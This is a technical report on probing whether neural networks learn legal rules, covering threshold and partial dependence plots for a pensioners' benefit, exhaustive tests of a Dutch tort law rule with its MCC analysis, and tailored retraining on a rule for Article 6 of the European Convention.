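The probe scores rise with the number of deciding cases and level off once there are thousands. A set of 50,000 many-failure cases contains fewer deciding cases than a set of 2,400 single-failure cases, which explains why the smaller set produced better networks. The first row also helps explain the 1993 failure, because with about one relevant case in 2,400, hardly any method could have found the distance condition from the data.

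The table does not fully isolate the cause, because the two-condition version also has no noise features. Rijsbosch varied the noise separately. Networks trained on many-failure cases scored about 74% on the single-failure test with all 52 noise features and about 85% with none. Removing the noise therefore helped, but much of the problem remained. Larger hidden layers helped less, raising the score to at most about 80%. When Rijsbosch kept adding many-failure cases, the score rose to about 90%, as one would expect if deciding cases are rare but not absent.

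### How to make and read a threshold plot

Probe accuracy shows that a network is wrong about age without showing which ages it gets wrong. The threshold plot supplies that. For the age condition, the procedure is as follows:

1. Take the age probe set, which has 1,000 cases for each combination of age and sex.
2. Run one trained network on all of them and average its outputs for each combination, without applying the 0.5 cut-off.
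3. Do the same for the other 49 networks and average the results.
4. Plot age on the horizontal axis and mean output on the vertical axis, and join the points for women in one curve and the points for men in another.

Each point is the mean of 50,000 outputs. Ideally, the women's curve jumps from 0 to 1 at age 60 and the men's at 65.

If the output is already close to 1 at age 10, which is clearly too low, age has little or no effect on the output. If the curve starts near 0 and ends near 1, the turning point gives the effective age limit. The gap between the two curves shows how much the applicant's sex matters, and the slope shows how abruptly the average output changes with age.

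The distance plot has one curve for in-patients and one for out-patients. The in-patient curve should start at 1 and drop to 0 at 50 miles, where the out-patient curve should rise from 0 to 1. A network that ignores distance produces two flat lines, and one that uses distance but ignores the type of patient produces two curves that move together. Merging the two types into one curve would make the plot useless, because a perfect network would then average 0.5 at every distance.

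Steging and colleagues published these plots for the networks with three hidden layers. After many-failure training on the full benefit, neither pair of curves had the ideal shape. Single-failure training brought both pairs closer to it. With only 2,400 single-failure cases, the distance curves turned at the correct 50 miles, whereas Bench-Capon's out-patient curve had turned at 40. The age curves turned at 60 and 65 only after training on 50,000 single-failure cases. In the two-condition version, the curves were very close to the ideal and turned in the right places with either kind of training data.

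"The right places" means correct to within one step of the grid. On a five-year grid, a network with a limit of 56 for women gives the same answers as one with a limit of 60, because the grid contains no age from 56 to 59. Even a perfect network's plot slopes between the points at 55 and 60, crossing 0.5 at 57.5. The gap between the sexes is even harder to measure because it is exactly one step wide. A network with limits of 60 for women and 61 for men would produce the same plot as the correct rule and score 100% on the probe, although its gap would be one year instead of five.

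A finer grid near the limit solves this problem. Testing every age from 55 to 70 for both sexes, with 1,000 cases for each combination, takes 32,000 cases, fewer than the original probe set. The coarse grid is still needed for the rest of the range, where a network might make unexpected errors.

### What an average over 50 networks can hide

Averaging makes the results less dependent on luck, but the mean curve may not resemble the curve of any network in the group. In an example made up for this report, one group has 50 networks that each jump from 0 to 1 at a single age, ten each at 50, 55, 60, 65 and 70. A second group has 50 identical networks whose output rises gradually. The two groups could have similar mean curves.

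| Age | Sharp networks answering 1 | Their mean output | Output of every gradual network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 0 of 50 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| 50 | 10 of 50 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 55 | 20 of 50 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| 60 | 30 of 50 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| 65 | 40 of 50 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| 70 | 50 of 50 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

The two groups of networks produce the same plot, with a turning point between 55 and 60, but their decisions about applicants differ greatly. With a 0.5 cut-off, all the gradual networks classify every age on the grid correctly under the rule for women, but only ten of the sharp networks do. Of the other sharp networks, 20 accept women who are too young and 20 reject women who qualify. On a grid from 5 to 100, the gradual networks would score 100% for women and the sharp ones would average 94%.

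The mean output can also cross 0.5 at the right age when some networks ignore age completely. If 30 networks apply the limit of 60 perfectly and 20 accept everyone, the mean output is 0.4 below age 60 and 1 from 60 onwards. The curve crosses 0.5 exactly where it should, and the 20 failures are visible only in its height below 60.

Trained networks sometimes fall into separate groups like this. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes tasks on which some training runs succeed and others fail, depending on their random starting points. As the networks grow larger, the average score rises gradually while the most common score jumps. *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (2026), a study of small networks that generalise suddenly during training, recommends reporting how often an effect occurs over many runs instead of presenting one run as typical. For the age condition, that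 would mean stating how many of the 50 networks had both limits right.

The simplest remedy is to draw all 50 curves faintly behind the mean. Sharp networks then appear as a row of steps and gradual ones as a single slope. A band showing the standard deviation at each age also distinguishes the two kinds. In the example, it is 0.49 at age 55 for the sharp networks and 0 for the gradual ones.

Unlike a spread band, a confidence band shows how precisely the runs determine the mean. Golchian and Wright (2025), in *Imputation Uncertainty in Interpretable Machine Learning Methods*, set out the calculation for curves averaged over several trained models. When each model has its own fresh data, as in the replication, the variance of the mean is the variance between models divided by the number of models. With 50 sharp networks, the 95% confidence band at age 55 would reach only about 0.14 above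 and below the mean. More runs would narrow it further, even though individual networks still gave opposite outputs for a woman of 55. With real records, researchers usually have to draw overlapping samples from one data set, which makes the band from the simple formula too narrow. Golchian and Wright correct for this and retrain the model 15 times, following earlier recommendations.

### Partial dependence and individual curves

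Even a single network's curve is an average, because each point combines 1,000 applicants with different capital, contributions and distances. A network adds up weighted inputs, so low capital could partly make up for low age. It might accept a woman of 55 with no savings and refuse another of the same age with £2,900, but the plot would show only a slope.

Statisticians have studied this problem in a closely related tool, the partial dependence plot. To make one for age, as *Explainable Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2026) describes, an analyst sets everyone's age to the same value, leaves their other features unchanged, and averages the model's predictions. Repeating this for a range of ages gives the curve. In symbols, the height at age x is

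(1/N) × [f(x, c₁) + f(x, c₂) + … + f(x, c_N)]

where f is the model's output, N is the number of people and cᵢ stands for all the other features of person i. A threshold plot uses the same formula with a selected group of people, namely those who satisfy every other condition, and a separate curve for each sex or type of patient.

The selection matters a great deal for the distance condition. On an ordinary many-failure test set, a perfect network's partial dependence plot for distance is a flat line, which normally suggests that a feature has no effect. Half of the applicants in such a set are eligible, and about half of the eligible applicants are spouses of in-patients. If the analyst sets every distance to 20 miles, only the in-patients' spouses among them remain eligible, so the mean output is about 0.25. At 80 miles, only the out-patients' spouses remain eligible, and the mean is again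 about 0.25.

Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013), in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*, proposed individual conditional expectation plots for such cases. These plots have a separate curve for each person, showing how the prediction would change if only the chosen feature changed. The partial dependence curve is the average of these curves. For the distance condition, half of the eligible applicants' curves would drop at 50 miles and the other half would rise.

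The researchers tried the method on a model of 156 patients treated for depression with either cognitive therapy or the drug paroxetine. The partial dependence plot was flat, as if treatment made no difference. The individual curves showed predicted differences of up to three points in either direction on a standard depression scale, which the researchers considered clinically significant. The model generally predicted better results from cognitive therapy for married patients and from paroxetine for unmarried ones.

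A tester can use a probe set in the same way, by drawing a curve of output against age for each of a sample of backgrounds. If the network applies a single age limit to women, all their curves jump at the same age. If the limit shifts with capital, the jumps come at different ages, and colouring the curves by capital would reveal the pattern. But the curves cover only the backgrounds the tester has chosen. If those backgrounds all satisfy every other condition, the curves don't show how the network treats age in applicants who fail on capital or contributions. To find out, the tester has to draw further curves for those applicants, for whom the correct output is 0 at every age.

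Both kinds of plot become unreliable when features are correlated. Changing one feature alone can create combinations that do not occur in the data, and Apley (2016), in *Visualizing the Effects of Predictor Variables in Black Box Supervised Learning Models*, warns that partial dependence plots then rely on predictions far outside the range of the training cases. Apley's alternative, the accumulated local effects plot, adds up small changes in output among cases whose real values are close to the one in question. Goldstein and colleagues describe a neural network that predicted the quality of white wine. For many wines with little alcohol, the predicted score fell and then rose again as the pH increased, but the data contained no such wines at the pH values where it rose. They suggest marking each case's actual value on its curve to show which parts have no data behind them.

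Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, proved a more exact version of the point. If the features are independent, adding up the partial dependence curves gives the best approximation of a model by a sum of separate effects. This no longer holds when the features are dependent, and even when they are independent, the best sum can describe the model poorly. For a balanced exclusive-or, for example, both curves are flat, so their sum is constant.

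The generator draws most of the benefit's features independently, but the probe cases are still unlike the training data. A many-failure set of 2,400 contains only one or two applicants who are too young but meet every other condition, whereas all the refused cases in the age probe are of this kind. Some of them could not exist, such as a five-year-old who is married to the patient and has paid four years of contributions. That child is still ineligible under the rule, so accepting the application is evidence that the network has not learned it. In practice, however, a wrong answer about a man of 63 would do far more harm than one about a child of five.

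## Dutch tort law: testing against all 1,024 combinations

The pensioners' benefit has too many possible applicants to test them all, so its probe sets only sample the possibilities. Steging and colleagues therefore also used a part of Dutch tort law with ten yes-or-no features, which allow 2¹⁰ = 1,024 different cases, and tested their networks on every one. Although the law is real, the cases are still artificial.

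### Articles 6:162 and 6:163

Tort law determines when someone who harms another person must compensate them, usually with money. Zheng and Verheij give an example in *Rules, Cases and Arguments in Artificial Intelligence and Law*, in which John bumps into Mary's antique vase and breaks it. Under article 6:162 of the Dutch Civil Code, John must pay Mary the vase's value of €900 because she suffered damage, his act was unlawful, the act can be imputed to him, and it caused the damage.

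An act is unlawful if it violates someone's right, a statutory duty or the unwritten law of proper social conduct. John violated Mary's property right. A ground of justification can make such an act lawful. Kottenhagen and Kottenhagen-Edzes give self-defence and force majeure as examples in *Tort and Regulatory Law*. An act is imputable to a person who is at fault, or who is answerable for it by law or by common opinion. Under Article 6:163, there is no duty to repair the damage if the violated rule was not meant to protect against that kind of damage.

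Steging and colleagues took their version of the rule from Verheij's 2017 formalisation. The rule has five conditions, all of which must hold.

| Condition | In words | In logic |
|---|---|---|
| Damage | Someone suffered damage through another person's act | damage |
| Causation | The act caused the damage | cause |
| Imputability | The act is imputable through fault, by law or by common opinion | fault ∨ law ∨ opinion |
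| Unlawfulness | The act violated unwritten law, or violated a duty or a right without justification | unwritten ∨ (duty ∧ ¬justified) ∨ (right ∧ ¬justified) |
| Purpose | Any statutory duty violated was meant to prevent such damage | ¬(duty ∧ ¬purpose) |

Violation of a statutory duty appears in two conditions. It helps make the act unlawful, but it also makes the duty's purpose relevant. A tester therefore cannot always vary unlawfulness while holding the other conditions fixed, although this was possible for each of the six conditions of the benefit.

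### Counting the rows

A duty to repair exists in 112 of the 1,024 rows. Damage and causation must both be true, which leaves eight features free to vary. Imputability requires at least one of three grounds (fault, law or opinion), so seven of their eight combinations satisfy it.

The other five features have 32 combinations. If the act violated no statutory duty, it is unlawful in five of the eight combinations of right, unwritten law and justification. Purpose makes no difference in this case, so both of its values count, which gives ten combinations. If the act did violate a statutory duty, purpose must be true, and the act is unlawful in six of the eight combinations. So 16 of the 32 combinations meet both the unlawfulness and purpose conditions, and 7 × 16 = 112.

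The same arithmetic gives the two probe sets that Steging and colleagues built:

- **Imputability:** The tester takes the 16 combinations that satisfy unlawfulness and purpose, and pairs each with all eight combinations of fault, law and opinion. This gives 8 × 16 = 128 rows, of which 112, or 87.5%, have the answer yes.
- **Unlawfulness:** The tester takes the seven combinations that satisfy imputability, and pairs each with the 24 combinations of the other five features that satisfy the purpose condition. This gives 7 × 24 = 168 rows, of which 112, or 66.67%, have the answer yes.

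Both sets contain every background that satisfies the other conditions, whereas the probe sets for the benefit paired each age with a sample of backgrounds.

The 2021 papers swap the names of the formulas for the two conditions. They call the formula with fault, law and opinion "unlawfulness" and the one with the three kinds of violation "imputability", the reverse of the statute and Verheij's formalisation. The data sets have the right names, since varying fault, law and opinion gives 128 rows with 87.5% positive answers, as in the set named "imputability". Steging's 2022 slides give the correct name, but the 2023 description of the data sets still has the two switched.

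### A complete table for one version of the law

Because the table contains every combination, a tester can list and count all of a network's errors. But the table's answers come from the formula, and a Dutch court would not always agree with them.

Zheng and Verheij describe a 1958 case in which a military aircraft damaged a power line and cut off a textile factory's electricity. The state had violated a statutory duty, but that duty was not meant to protect the factory, so under the formula the purpose condition fails and the state owes the factory nothing. The court nevertheless ordered compensation, because the state had also violated unwritten law by creating a dangerous situation. If a violation of unwritten law always made up for the failed purpose condition, 28 of the 1,024 answers would change, by this report's count, and a network that scored 100% against the formula would get those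 28 wrong.

The table also reflects the law of one period. Until 1919, only violations of rights and statutory duties counted as unlawful. The Dutch Supreme Court then added violations of unwritten law, in a case where one Amsterdam printer had bribed another's employee for commercial information. In 56 of the table's 112 positive rows, the act is unlawful only because it violates unwritten law, so the decision would have changed those answers from no to yes.

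Much of the difficulty of a real case lies in deciding the inputs to the truth table. In 1965, the Dutch Supreme Court considered a case in which a delivery man left a cellar hatch open in a café and a customer fell through it. To decide whether the delivery man had violated unwritten law, the court weighed the likelihood and severity of an accident against the difficulty of taking precautions and the benefits of the activity. It then split the damage equally between the customer and the delivery man's employer. In the experiment, whether someone violated unwritten law is already given as an input, and the output cannot represent a split in damages.

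### Training on every row and on a third of them

The networks had the same three hidden-layer shapes as before, but with ten inputs. Steging and colleagues again repeated everything 50 times. Half of the cases in every training set had the answer yes. The larger sets had 5,000 cases and included every row of the table, with about 22 copies of each positive row and two or three of each negative row.

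After this training, the networks with one and two hidden layers were right on every row in all 50 runs, and those with three averaged 99.76%. Networks of this size can therefore reproduce the rule, including its exceptions, although different rules can produce the same table. Steging and colleagues remark that anyone who had all the cases could look up the answer. A more realistic test is whether a network can work out the rest of the table from part of it, so they also trained networks on sets of 500 cases, which covered 35.35% of the table's rows.

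That percentage amounts to 362 rows, which is exactly 112 + 250. The 500 cases therefore appear to have included all 112 positive rows, most of them twice, and 250 different negative rows out of 912. If so, every row the networks had not seen was negative.

The table shows the mean accuracies after training on 500 cases. The last three rows are this report's calculations for comparison.

| Network | Ordinary test, half positive | All 1,024 rows | Unlawfulness probe | Imputability probe |
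|---|---|---|---|---|
| One hidden layer | 98.45% | 97.24% | 92.80% | 91.22% |
| Two hidden layers | 99.03% | 98.27% | 95.71% | 94.38% |
| Three hidden layers | 98.23% | 96.83% | 92.96% | 91.45% |
| (always yes) | 50% | 10.94% | 66.67% | 87.5% |
| (always no) | 50% | 89.06% | 33.33% | 12.5% |
| (ignores imputability, otherwise perfect) | 99.12% | 98.44% | 100% | 87.5% |

A system that ignored imputability would score 99.12% on the ordinary test, higher than any of the three kinds of network. Imputability decides the outcome in only 16 rows, where the act was unlawful and caused damage but none of the three grounds of imputability applies. The ordinary test therefore cannot show whether a network has learned that condition.

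The training data has the same weakness. For each condition, the next table gives the number of rows in which only that condition fails, and the average number of those rows in a set of 500 cases. Both columns are this report's own calculations, which assume that each negative row had a 250/912 chance of being included.

| Condition | Rows in which it alone fails | Expected among the 500 cases |
|---|---|---|
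| Damage | 112 | about 31 |
| Causation | 112 | about 31 |
| Unlawfulness | 56 | about 15 |
| Purpose | 42 | about 12 |
| Imputability | 16 | about 4 |

The other 574 negative rows fail at least two conditions. Imputability comes last because it fails in only one of eight combinations, whereas damage fails in half of all rows. The same thing happened with the benefit, where the networks missed the conditions that decided the fewest training cases. Here the shortage of deciding cases comes from the form of the rule, since nobody designed the negative cases to fail several conditions.

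Nearly all the networks' errors consisted of imposing a duty that did not exist. The two test scores together reveal this because the ordinary test gives positive and negative rows equal weight, while the complete table is 89% negative. Networks with three hidden layers scored 96.83% on the complete table, which means about 32 wrong rows. If all of those are negative rows, the score on the ordinary test should be 98.22%, and the published figure is 98.23%. The figures for the other two network shapes agree just as closely.

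All the errors on the probe sets must then be on negative rows too. The networks with three hidden layers misclassified an average of about 11 of the 16 negative rows in the imputability probe and about 12 of the 56 in the unlawfulness probe. These 72 rows are 8% of all negative rows but contain about 70% of the errors.

### Why 91% can be a poor score

An accuracy of 91.45% on the imputability probe is only about four points better than always answering yes, which is correct for seven-eighths of the rows.

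One remedy is to report the mean output separately for rows where the condition is true and rows where it is false. The ideal values are 1 and 0. If a network's outputs are all close to 0 or 1, the two means also determine its accuracy:

accuracy = p × m₁ + (1 − p) × (1 − m₀)

Here p is the share of positive rows, and m₁ and m₀ are the mean outputs on the positive and negative rows, respectively. A network that outputs 1 (yes) for every row has m₁ = m₀ = 1, so its accuracy equals p.

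When the outputs lie between 0 and 1, the mean output is less closely tied to accuracy on the negative rows, because sharp and gradual outputs can have the same mean, as in the threshold plots. A tester then needs both measures.

Another way to correct for the uneven mix is the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which Steging used in his slides. It condenses a network's right and wrong answers into one number:

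MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

TP and TN are the numbers of correct yes and no answers, and FP and FN are the numbers of wrong yes and no answers. A perfect classifier scores 1 and one that is always wrong scores −1. If a network gives every case the same answer, the formula becomes 0/0, which by convention counts as 0.

The following example applies the formula to four imaginary networks on the 128 rows of the imputability probe.

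| Network | Positive rows correct | Negative rows correct | Accuracy | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answers yes | 112 of 112 | 0 of 16 | 87.5% | 0 |
| Too ready to answer yes | 112 of 112 | 5 of 16 | 91.4% | 0.53 |
| Too ready to answer no | 101 of 112 | 16 of 16 | 91.4% | 0.73 |
| Perfect | 112 of 112 | 16 of 16 | 100% | 1 |

The two networks in the middle each make 11 errors and have the same accuracy. The MCC is lower for the first because its errors fall on the small group of negative rows, where it gets most answers wrong. As a single number, the MCC does not show which kind of error a network makes, so the two separate means remain useful beside it.

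### Published figures that do not fit together

Steging and colleagues published mean outputs for the networks with three hidden layers. After training on 500 cases, the mean was 1 on the positive rows of both probe sets. On the negative rows, it was 0.018 for unlawfulness and 0.875 for imputability. The researchers concluded that the networks had "largely ignored the concept of imputability" despite their high accuracy on the ordinary test.

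These means are supposed to come from the same 50 runs as the accuracies, but the two sets of figures are incompatible. The check is this report's own:

- **Unlawfulness:** A mean of 0.018 over 56 negative rows gives a total output of about 1. Each wrong answer needs an output of at least 0.5, so a network can have made no more than two errors on average. Its accuracy on the probe would be at least 98.8%, but the published figure is 92.96%.
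- **Imputability:** A mean of 0.875 over 16 negative rows gives a total output of 14. Eleven wrong answers could contribute at most 11, and the five correct ones less than 2.5, which is not enough. At least 12 of the 16 answers must have been wrong, so the accuracy could not exceed 90.6%. The published figure is 91.45%.

The most likely explanation is that the means describe a single network. One error in 56 rows is 0.018, and 14 errors in 16 rows is exactly 0.875. The means for the networks trained on all the rows also suggest this, because they are exactly 0 and 1, as they would be for one perfect network. Yet the 50 networks with three hidden layers averaged 99.5% on the imputability probe, so some of them must have made mistakes. The value 0.875 is also the share of positive rows in the imputability probe, so somebody may have copied the wrong figure, but that would not explain the 0.018.

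The MCC of 0.2582 that Steging's slides give alongside the accuracy of 91.45% does not fit either. If the networks classified every positive row correctly, as the other scores indicate, a network with that average accuracy would have an MCC of about 0.54. Large differences between runs could lower the average MCC, but not below about 0.32, which it would reach only if a third of the networks were perfect and the rest classified every row as positive.

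The accuracies are the more trustworthy figures, because the scores on the ordinary test and on the complete table agree closely. They support a milder version of the published conclusion. The networks with one or three hidden layers were wrong on about 70% of the cases that only imputability decides, and those with two hidden layers on about 45%. For unlawfulness, the published mean makes the networks look better than they were. With three hidden layers, the mean of 0.018 suggests that they were wrong on 2% of the cases that only unlawfulness decides, but they were wrong on about 21%.

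### Answers on rows that were not in the training data

Because the table is complete, a tester who records which cases were used in training can also score the remaining rows separately. Steging and colleagues did not publish such scores, but we can estimate them roughly. An average training set included about 4.4 of the 16 rows that only imputability decides, leaving 11.6 unseen. If the networks got their training cases right, all their errors were on the unseen rows. The networks with three hidden layers made about 10.9 errors, so they would have been wrong on roughly 94% of the unseen rows, compared with about 97% for one hidden layer and 62% for two.

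For unlawfulness, the same estimate gives errors on about 30% of the unseen deciding rows with one or three hidden layers, and 18% with two. The networks therefore extended what they had learned about unlawfulness to most new cases. For imputability, they seem to have done little more than memorise the few refusals that depended on it alone. An average training set contained about 35 rows with no ground of imputability, but in about 31 of them another condition also failed, which was enough to explain the refusal.

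Any function that matches the labels on the training rows fits the training data equally well, whatever it returns on unseen rows. In *Generalization on the Unseen, Logic Reasoning and Degree Curriculum*, Abbe, Bengio and colleagues (2023) studied which of these functions networks learn. They trained networks on all inputs except those with a certain pattern, then examined the networks' answers on the excluded inputs.

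Their theory writes each yes-or-no input as 1 or −1. Every function of such inputs is a sum of terms, each a number multiplied by some of the inputs. The degree of a term is the number of inputs in it. For example, a × b has degree 2. It expresses exclusive-or, because it is −1 when exactly one input is −1, and 1 otherwise. Suppose the training data never contains a case in which both inputs are −1.

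| a | b | Correct answer, a × b | Simpler function, a + b − 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 (not in training) | 1 | −3 |

The function a + b − 1 has degree 1 and matches the correct answer on all three training rows, but it has the wrong sign on the fourth row. Abbe and colleagues use the term "minimum-degree interpolator" for the function that fits the training data with as little weight as possible on high-degree terms. They proved that certain simplified networks learn it, including the random features model, in which only the last layer learns and the earlier weights keep their random starting values. High-degree terms are weak in the output of the random nodes, so the last layer would need large weights to use them. Training that starts with the last layer's weights at zero finds the solution with the smallest weights.

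They also tested the prediction on transformers, the type of network behind language models. When only the first two of 15 inputs mattered, the transformers learned a function very close to a + b − 1. Ordinary multilayer networks like those in the tort law experiment showed the same tendency more weakly, with some weight left on the higher-degree terms.

The tendency would be harmful for imputability. If the training data contained no case in which fault, law and opinion were all absent, the constant answer "imputable" would fit every case, and a constant has degree 0. The tort law data was less extreme, because the missing rows were chosen at random and a few of the deciding ones remained. Abbe and colleagues distinguish these two situations, and their theorems cover only the one in which all the deciding cases are missing. Their theory therefore makes the networks' yes answers on the unseen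 imputability rows unsurprising, but it does not predict how often they would occur.

Later work has narrowed the claim. *On the Minimal Degree Bias in Generalization on the Unseen* (2024) found that the preference for low degree is weaker when inputs can take more than two values. It left open what else determines a transformer's answers, such as the influence of similar training cases. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (2026) describes a related preference in terms of sensitivity, the number of inputs that change the answer when flipped alone. It proves that, when there are enough inputs, a transformer with random weights has some combinations of inputs for which no single flip changes the answer. Such a transformer therefore cannot compute exclusive-or over many inputs, because every flip changes the answer to exclusive-or. The theory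 also predicts that transformers effectively cannot learn a function called FIRST, but in experiments they learned it at practical input lengths.

*Making Transformers Logical* (Ma, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) showed that changing the network can overcome the preference. Standard transformers trained on exclusive-or with one combination missing scored 100% on the combinations they had seen and 0% on the missing one, in all five runs. A transformer's attention weights control how much each part of the input affects the processing of the others. When the researchers added an adjustable mask that weakened the connections irrelevant to the rule, accuracy on the missing combination rose to 100%. Setting the starting weights to produce the same pattern did not help, because training erased it. On a majority vote among three inputs, the standard transformers got about 60% of the unseen cases right,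 and the mask raised this to 100%.

Their arithmetic experiments are closer to the tort law case, because the missing examples were chosen at random. Counting leading zeros, there are a million ways to multiply two three-digit numbers. After training on 3% of them, standard transformers got 6.5% of the remaining products completely right, and transformers with a mask got 77.5%. For addition, with only 0.4% of the pairs in the training data, the mask raised the score from 1% to 60%. But the researchers drew each mask by hand to match the task, for example by linking the digits that a person would add together. The mask, like Bench-Capon's single-failure training set, works because someone who knows the rule has built part of it in.

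## Article 6 of the European Convention: too many combinations to test them all

The tort law rule has ten yes-or-no features, so Steging and colleagues could test all 1,024 possible cases. In 2023 they studied a rule with 32 such features, whose truth table has 2³², or about 4.3 billion, rows. They tested each part of that rule on 5,000 sampled cases instead.

Running one small network on the whole table would take about 72 minutes at a million cases a second. But the study averaged its results over 100 networks, so the full test would take five days for each kind of training data, and each additional feature would double the time.

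### The rule and its five issues

Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a fair trial, and people who believe a state has denied them one can apply to the European Court of Human Rights. *Explainable AI Tools for Legal Reasoning about Cases* (Collenette, Atkinson and Bench-Capon, 2023) expresses the law on Article 6 as a logical structure. Its lowest level consists of factors, yes-or-no questions a lawyer can answer about a case, such as whether the applicant had free access to an interpreter. The factors determine five issues, and the verdict is positive only if all five hold. On its first pass, the program based on this structure matched 97% of the court's decisions. Machine-learning systems of the time typically predicted 70% to 85% correctly.

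Steging and colleagues generated artificial cases from a version with 32 factors, while the preprint by Collenette and colleagues lists 35. The last column below and the later calculations about individual factors are this report's own and use the 35-factor list.

| Issue | What must hold | Factors | Combinations that satisfy it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The applicant is a victim | 1 | 1 of 2 |
| 2 | The application is admissible | 3 | 1 of 8 |
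| 3 | The trial was fair and public | 16 | 144 of 65,536 |
| 4 | The applicant was presumed innocent | 3 | 1 of 8 |
| 5 | The applicant had the minimum rights of a defendant | 12 | 2 of 4,096 |

Steging and colleagues label the positive verdict "violation". This label seems to be reversed, because the wording of issues 3 to 5 suggests that the applicant did get a fair trial when all five issues hold. The reversal does not affect the experiment, because the network receives only ones and zeros.

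Issues 2 and 4 each require three factors to be true. Issue 5 requires eleven, including time to prepare a defence and access to a lawyer. Issue 3 also contains a condition that resembles exclusive-or. Normally the court must hear the case and announce its decision in public, but if there is a reason for privacy, such as public safety, it must do both in private. Publicity therefore counts for a positive verdict in some cases and against it in others, as distance did in the pensioners' benefit.

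### Retraining on a tailored set

The 2023 study adds a fourth step to the three in the 2021 method, retraining the network on a tailored training set. The full procedure is called Tailored Rationale Evaluation and Improvement. The probe results from the third step show which parts of the rule the new training data should emphasise.

The original training set had 5,000 cases, half of them positive. In each negative case at least one issue failed, and usually several did. Steging and colleagues then built a probe set of 5,000 cases for each issue, in which that issue's factors had random values and the other four issues held. The networks did worst on issues 3 and 5. The tailored set was the same size as the original training set and also half positive, but only one issue failed in each negative case, as in Bench-Capon's single-failure data.

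The table gives the mean Matthews correlation coefficients over 100 runs, multiplied by 100.

| Test set | After original training | After tailored training |
|---|---|---|
| Regular test | 99.49 | 99.90 |
| Probe for issue 1 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Probe for issue 2 | 99.80 | 100.0 |
| Probe for issue 3 | 93.09 | 98.34 |
| Probe for issue 4 | 99.99 | 100.0 |
| Probe for issue 5 | 94.94 | 99.08 |

The number of errors behind these scores depends on the share of positive cases. In a set of 5,000 cases, half of them positive, a score of 93.09 means about 170 errors. If all the factors of issue 3 had random values, only about 11 of the 5,000 cases would be positive, and two errors would be enough to produce the same score.

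The paper does not state the mix of positive and negative cases, but the results for issue 5 suggest that the sets were balanced. With purely random values, about 9% of the probe sets for issue 5 would contain no positive case. Their coefficient would count as 0, so the average could hardly exceed 91. Assuming balanced sets, retraining reduced the errors from about 170 to 40 on issue 3, from about 130 to 20 on issue 5, and from about 13 to 2 or 3 on the regular test.

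Steging and colleagues attribute the lower scores on issues 3 and 5 to the complexity of those issues. Complexity also affects how much the network can learn from each training case. Issue 1 depends on one factor, so every case that fails only issue 1 isolates the effect of that factor. A case that fails only issue 5 usually lacks five or six of the eleven required factors, so the network cannot learn from that case which of them mattered. The tailored set removed the overlap between issues, but the factors within an issue still overlap.

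By this report's calculation, about 500 of the tailored cases fail issue 5, but only about three of them fail it because of a single factor. If the generator for the original set made every combination of failed issues equally likely, that set would usually contain no such case.

### What the probes for issue 5 can miss

The probe sets have the same weakness. A balanced probe set for issue 5 has 2,500 negative cases, but if their factors are random, only about 13 lack exactly one of the eleven required factors. The retrained networks made about 20 errors on this set, so they could have misclassified every applicant denied just one right and still have scored 99.08.

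The gap is even wider for a single factor. A network that ignored the right to an interpreter would get about one case in 5,000 wrong. Equality of arms is the principle that neither side may have an unfair advantage in presenting its case. A network that ignored it in issue 3 would make five or six errors and score 99.8.

These calculations show that a probe set can fail to reveal a missing factor, just as an ordinary test set can fail to reveal a missing condition. They do not show that the networks ignored either factor. To reveal a missing factor, the tester can vary one factor at a time while keeping all the others at values that satisfy the rule.

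This part of the table is small enough to test without sampling. Multiplying the last column of the table of issues gives 1 × 1 × 144 × 1 × 2 = 288 positive combinations of the 35 factors. About 725,000 combinations satisfy at least four of the five issues, and a computer can run a small network on all of them in seconds. The remaining billions of rows fail two or more issues.

### Whether retraining spoils the test

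Each negative case in the tailored set fails one issue, as does each negative probe case. A critic can object that the probes are therefore no longer an independent test of the retrained network, but an ordinary held-out test drawn from the same kind of cases as the training data. All of Bench-Capon's networks, including those that ignored age, did well on test sets that resembled their training sets.

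Some probe cases will be exact copies of training cases. A tailored training set has 2,500 positive cases but only 288 different ones, so nearly every positive probe case will have occurred in training. About 80% of the probe cases that fail only issue 1 will also have occurred there.

The best evidence that the retrained networks did more than memorise the pattern of the probes comes from the regular test, where most negative cases fail several issues. The networks had never seen such a case, yet they scored 99.90, compared with 99.49 for networks trained on that kind of data. This improvement was not guaranteed. In the 2021 replication of the benefit experiment, training on 2,400 single-failure cases lowered accuracy on the many-failure test by almost three points.

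The reply has some force, but the regular test is fairly easy for a retrained network. A case that fails three issues has three grounds for a negative answer, and the network needs to recognise only one. Harder cases, of a kind rare in both training sets, would be a more convincing test. The cases that lack just one factor of issue 5 would work well, as long as the tester keeps them out of any further retraining.

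### Small, wrong and incomplete data

Real legal data sets are usually small and contain errors and gaps. Steging and colleagues therefore damaged the training data in three ways, one at a time, while keeping the test and probe sets clean.

They first varied the size of the training set from 10 to 40,000 cases. Both kinds of network improved with more data, on the probes and on the regular test. The tailored networks did better at every size, and by the most when the training set was small. This is encouraging for law, where researchers often have few cases, but someone still has to find or write cases that fail only one issue.

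To imitate inconsistent decisions, the researchers flipped a share of the true-or-false factors and left the verdicts unchanged. The tailored networks kept their lead on the regular test until about 30% of the factors were wrong, and on the probes until about 40%. The scores fell to about zero at around 50%, where a factor is as likely to be wrong as right and so carries no information.

The lead may have disappeared because single-failure cases are easier to mislabel. If a case fails only issue 1, one flip removes the only reason for its negative verdict, so the case should now be positive but is still labelled negative. A case that fails several issues still has other reasons for a negative verdict after the flip. Steging and colleagues consider error rates above 30% uncommon in practice, since they would mean about ten wrong facts in every case.

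To simulate missing facts, the researchers replaced a share of the values with 0.5, halfway between false and true. Scores fell as more facts went missing, but the tailored networks stayed ahead until every value was 0.5 and no network could distinguish the cases. The paper gives the size of the damaged training sets as 50,000 cases in one place and 5,000 in another, so the results are hard to compare exactly with those for clean data.

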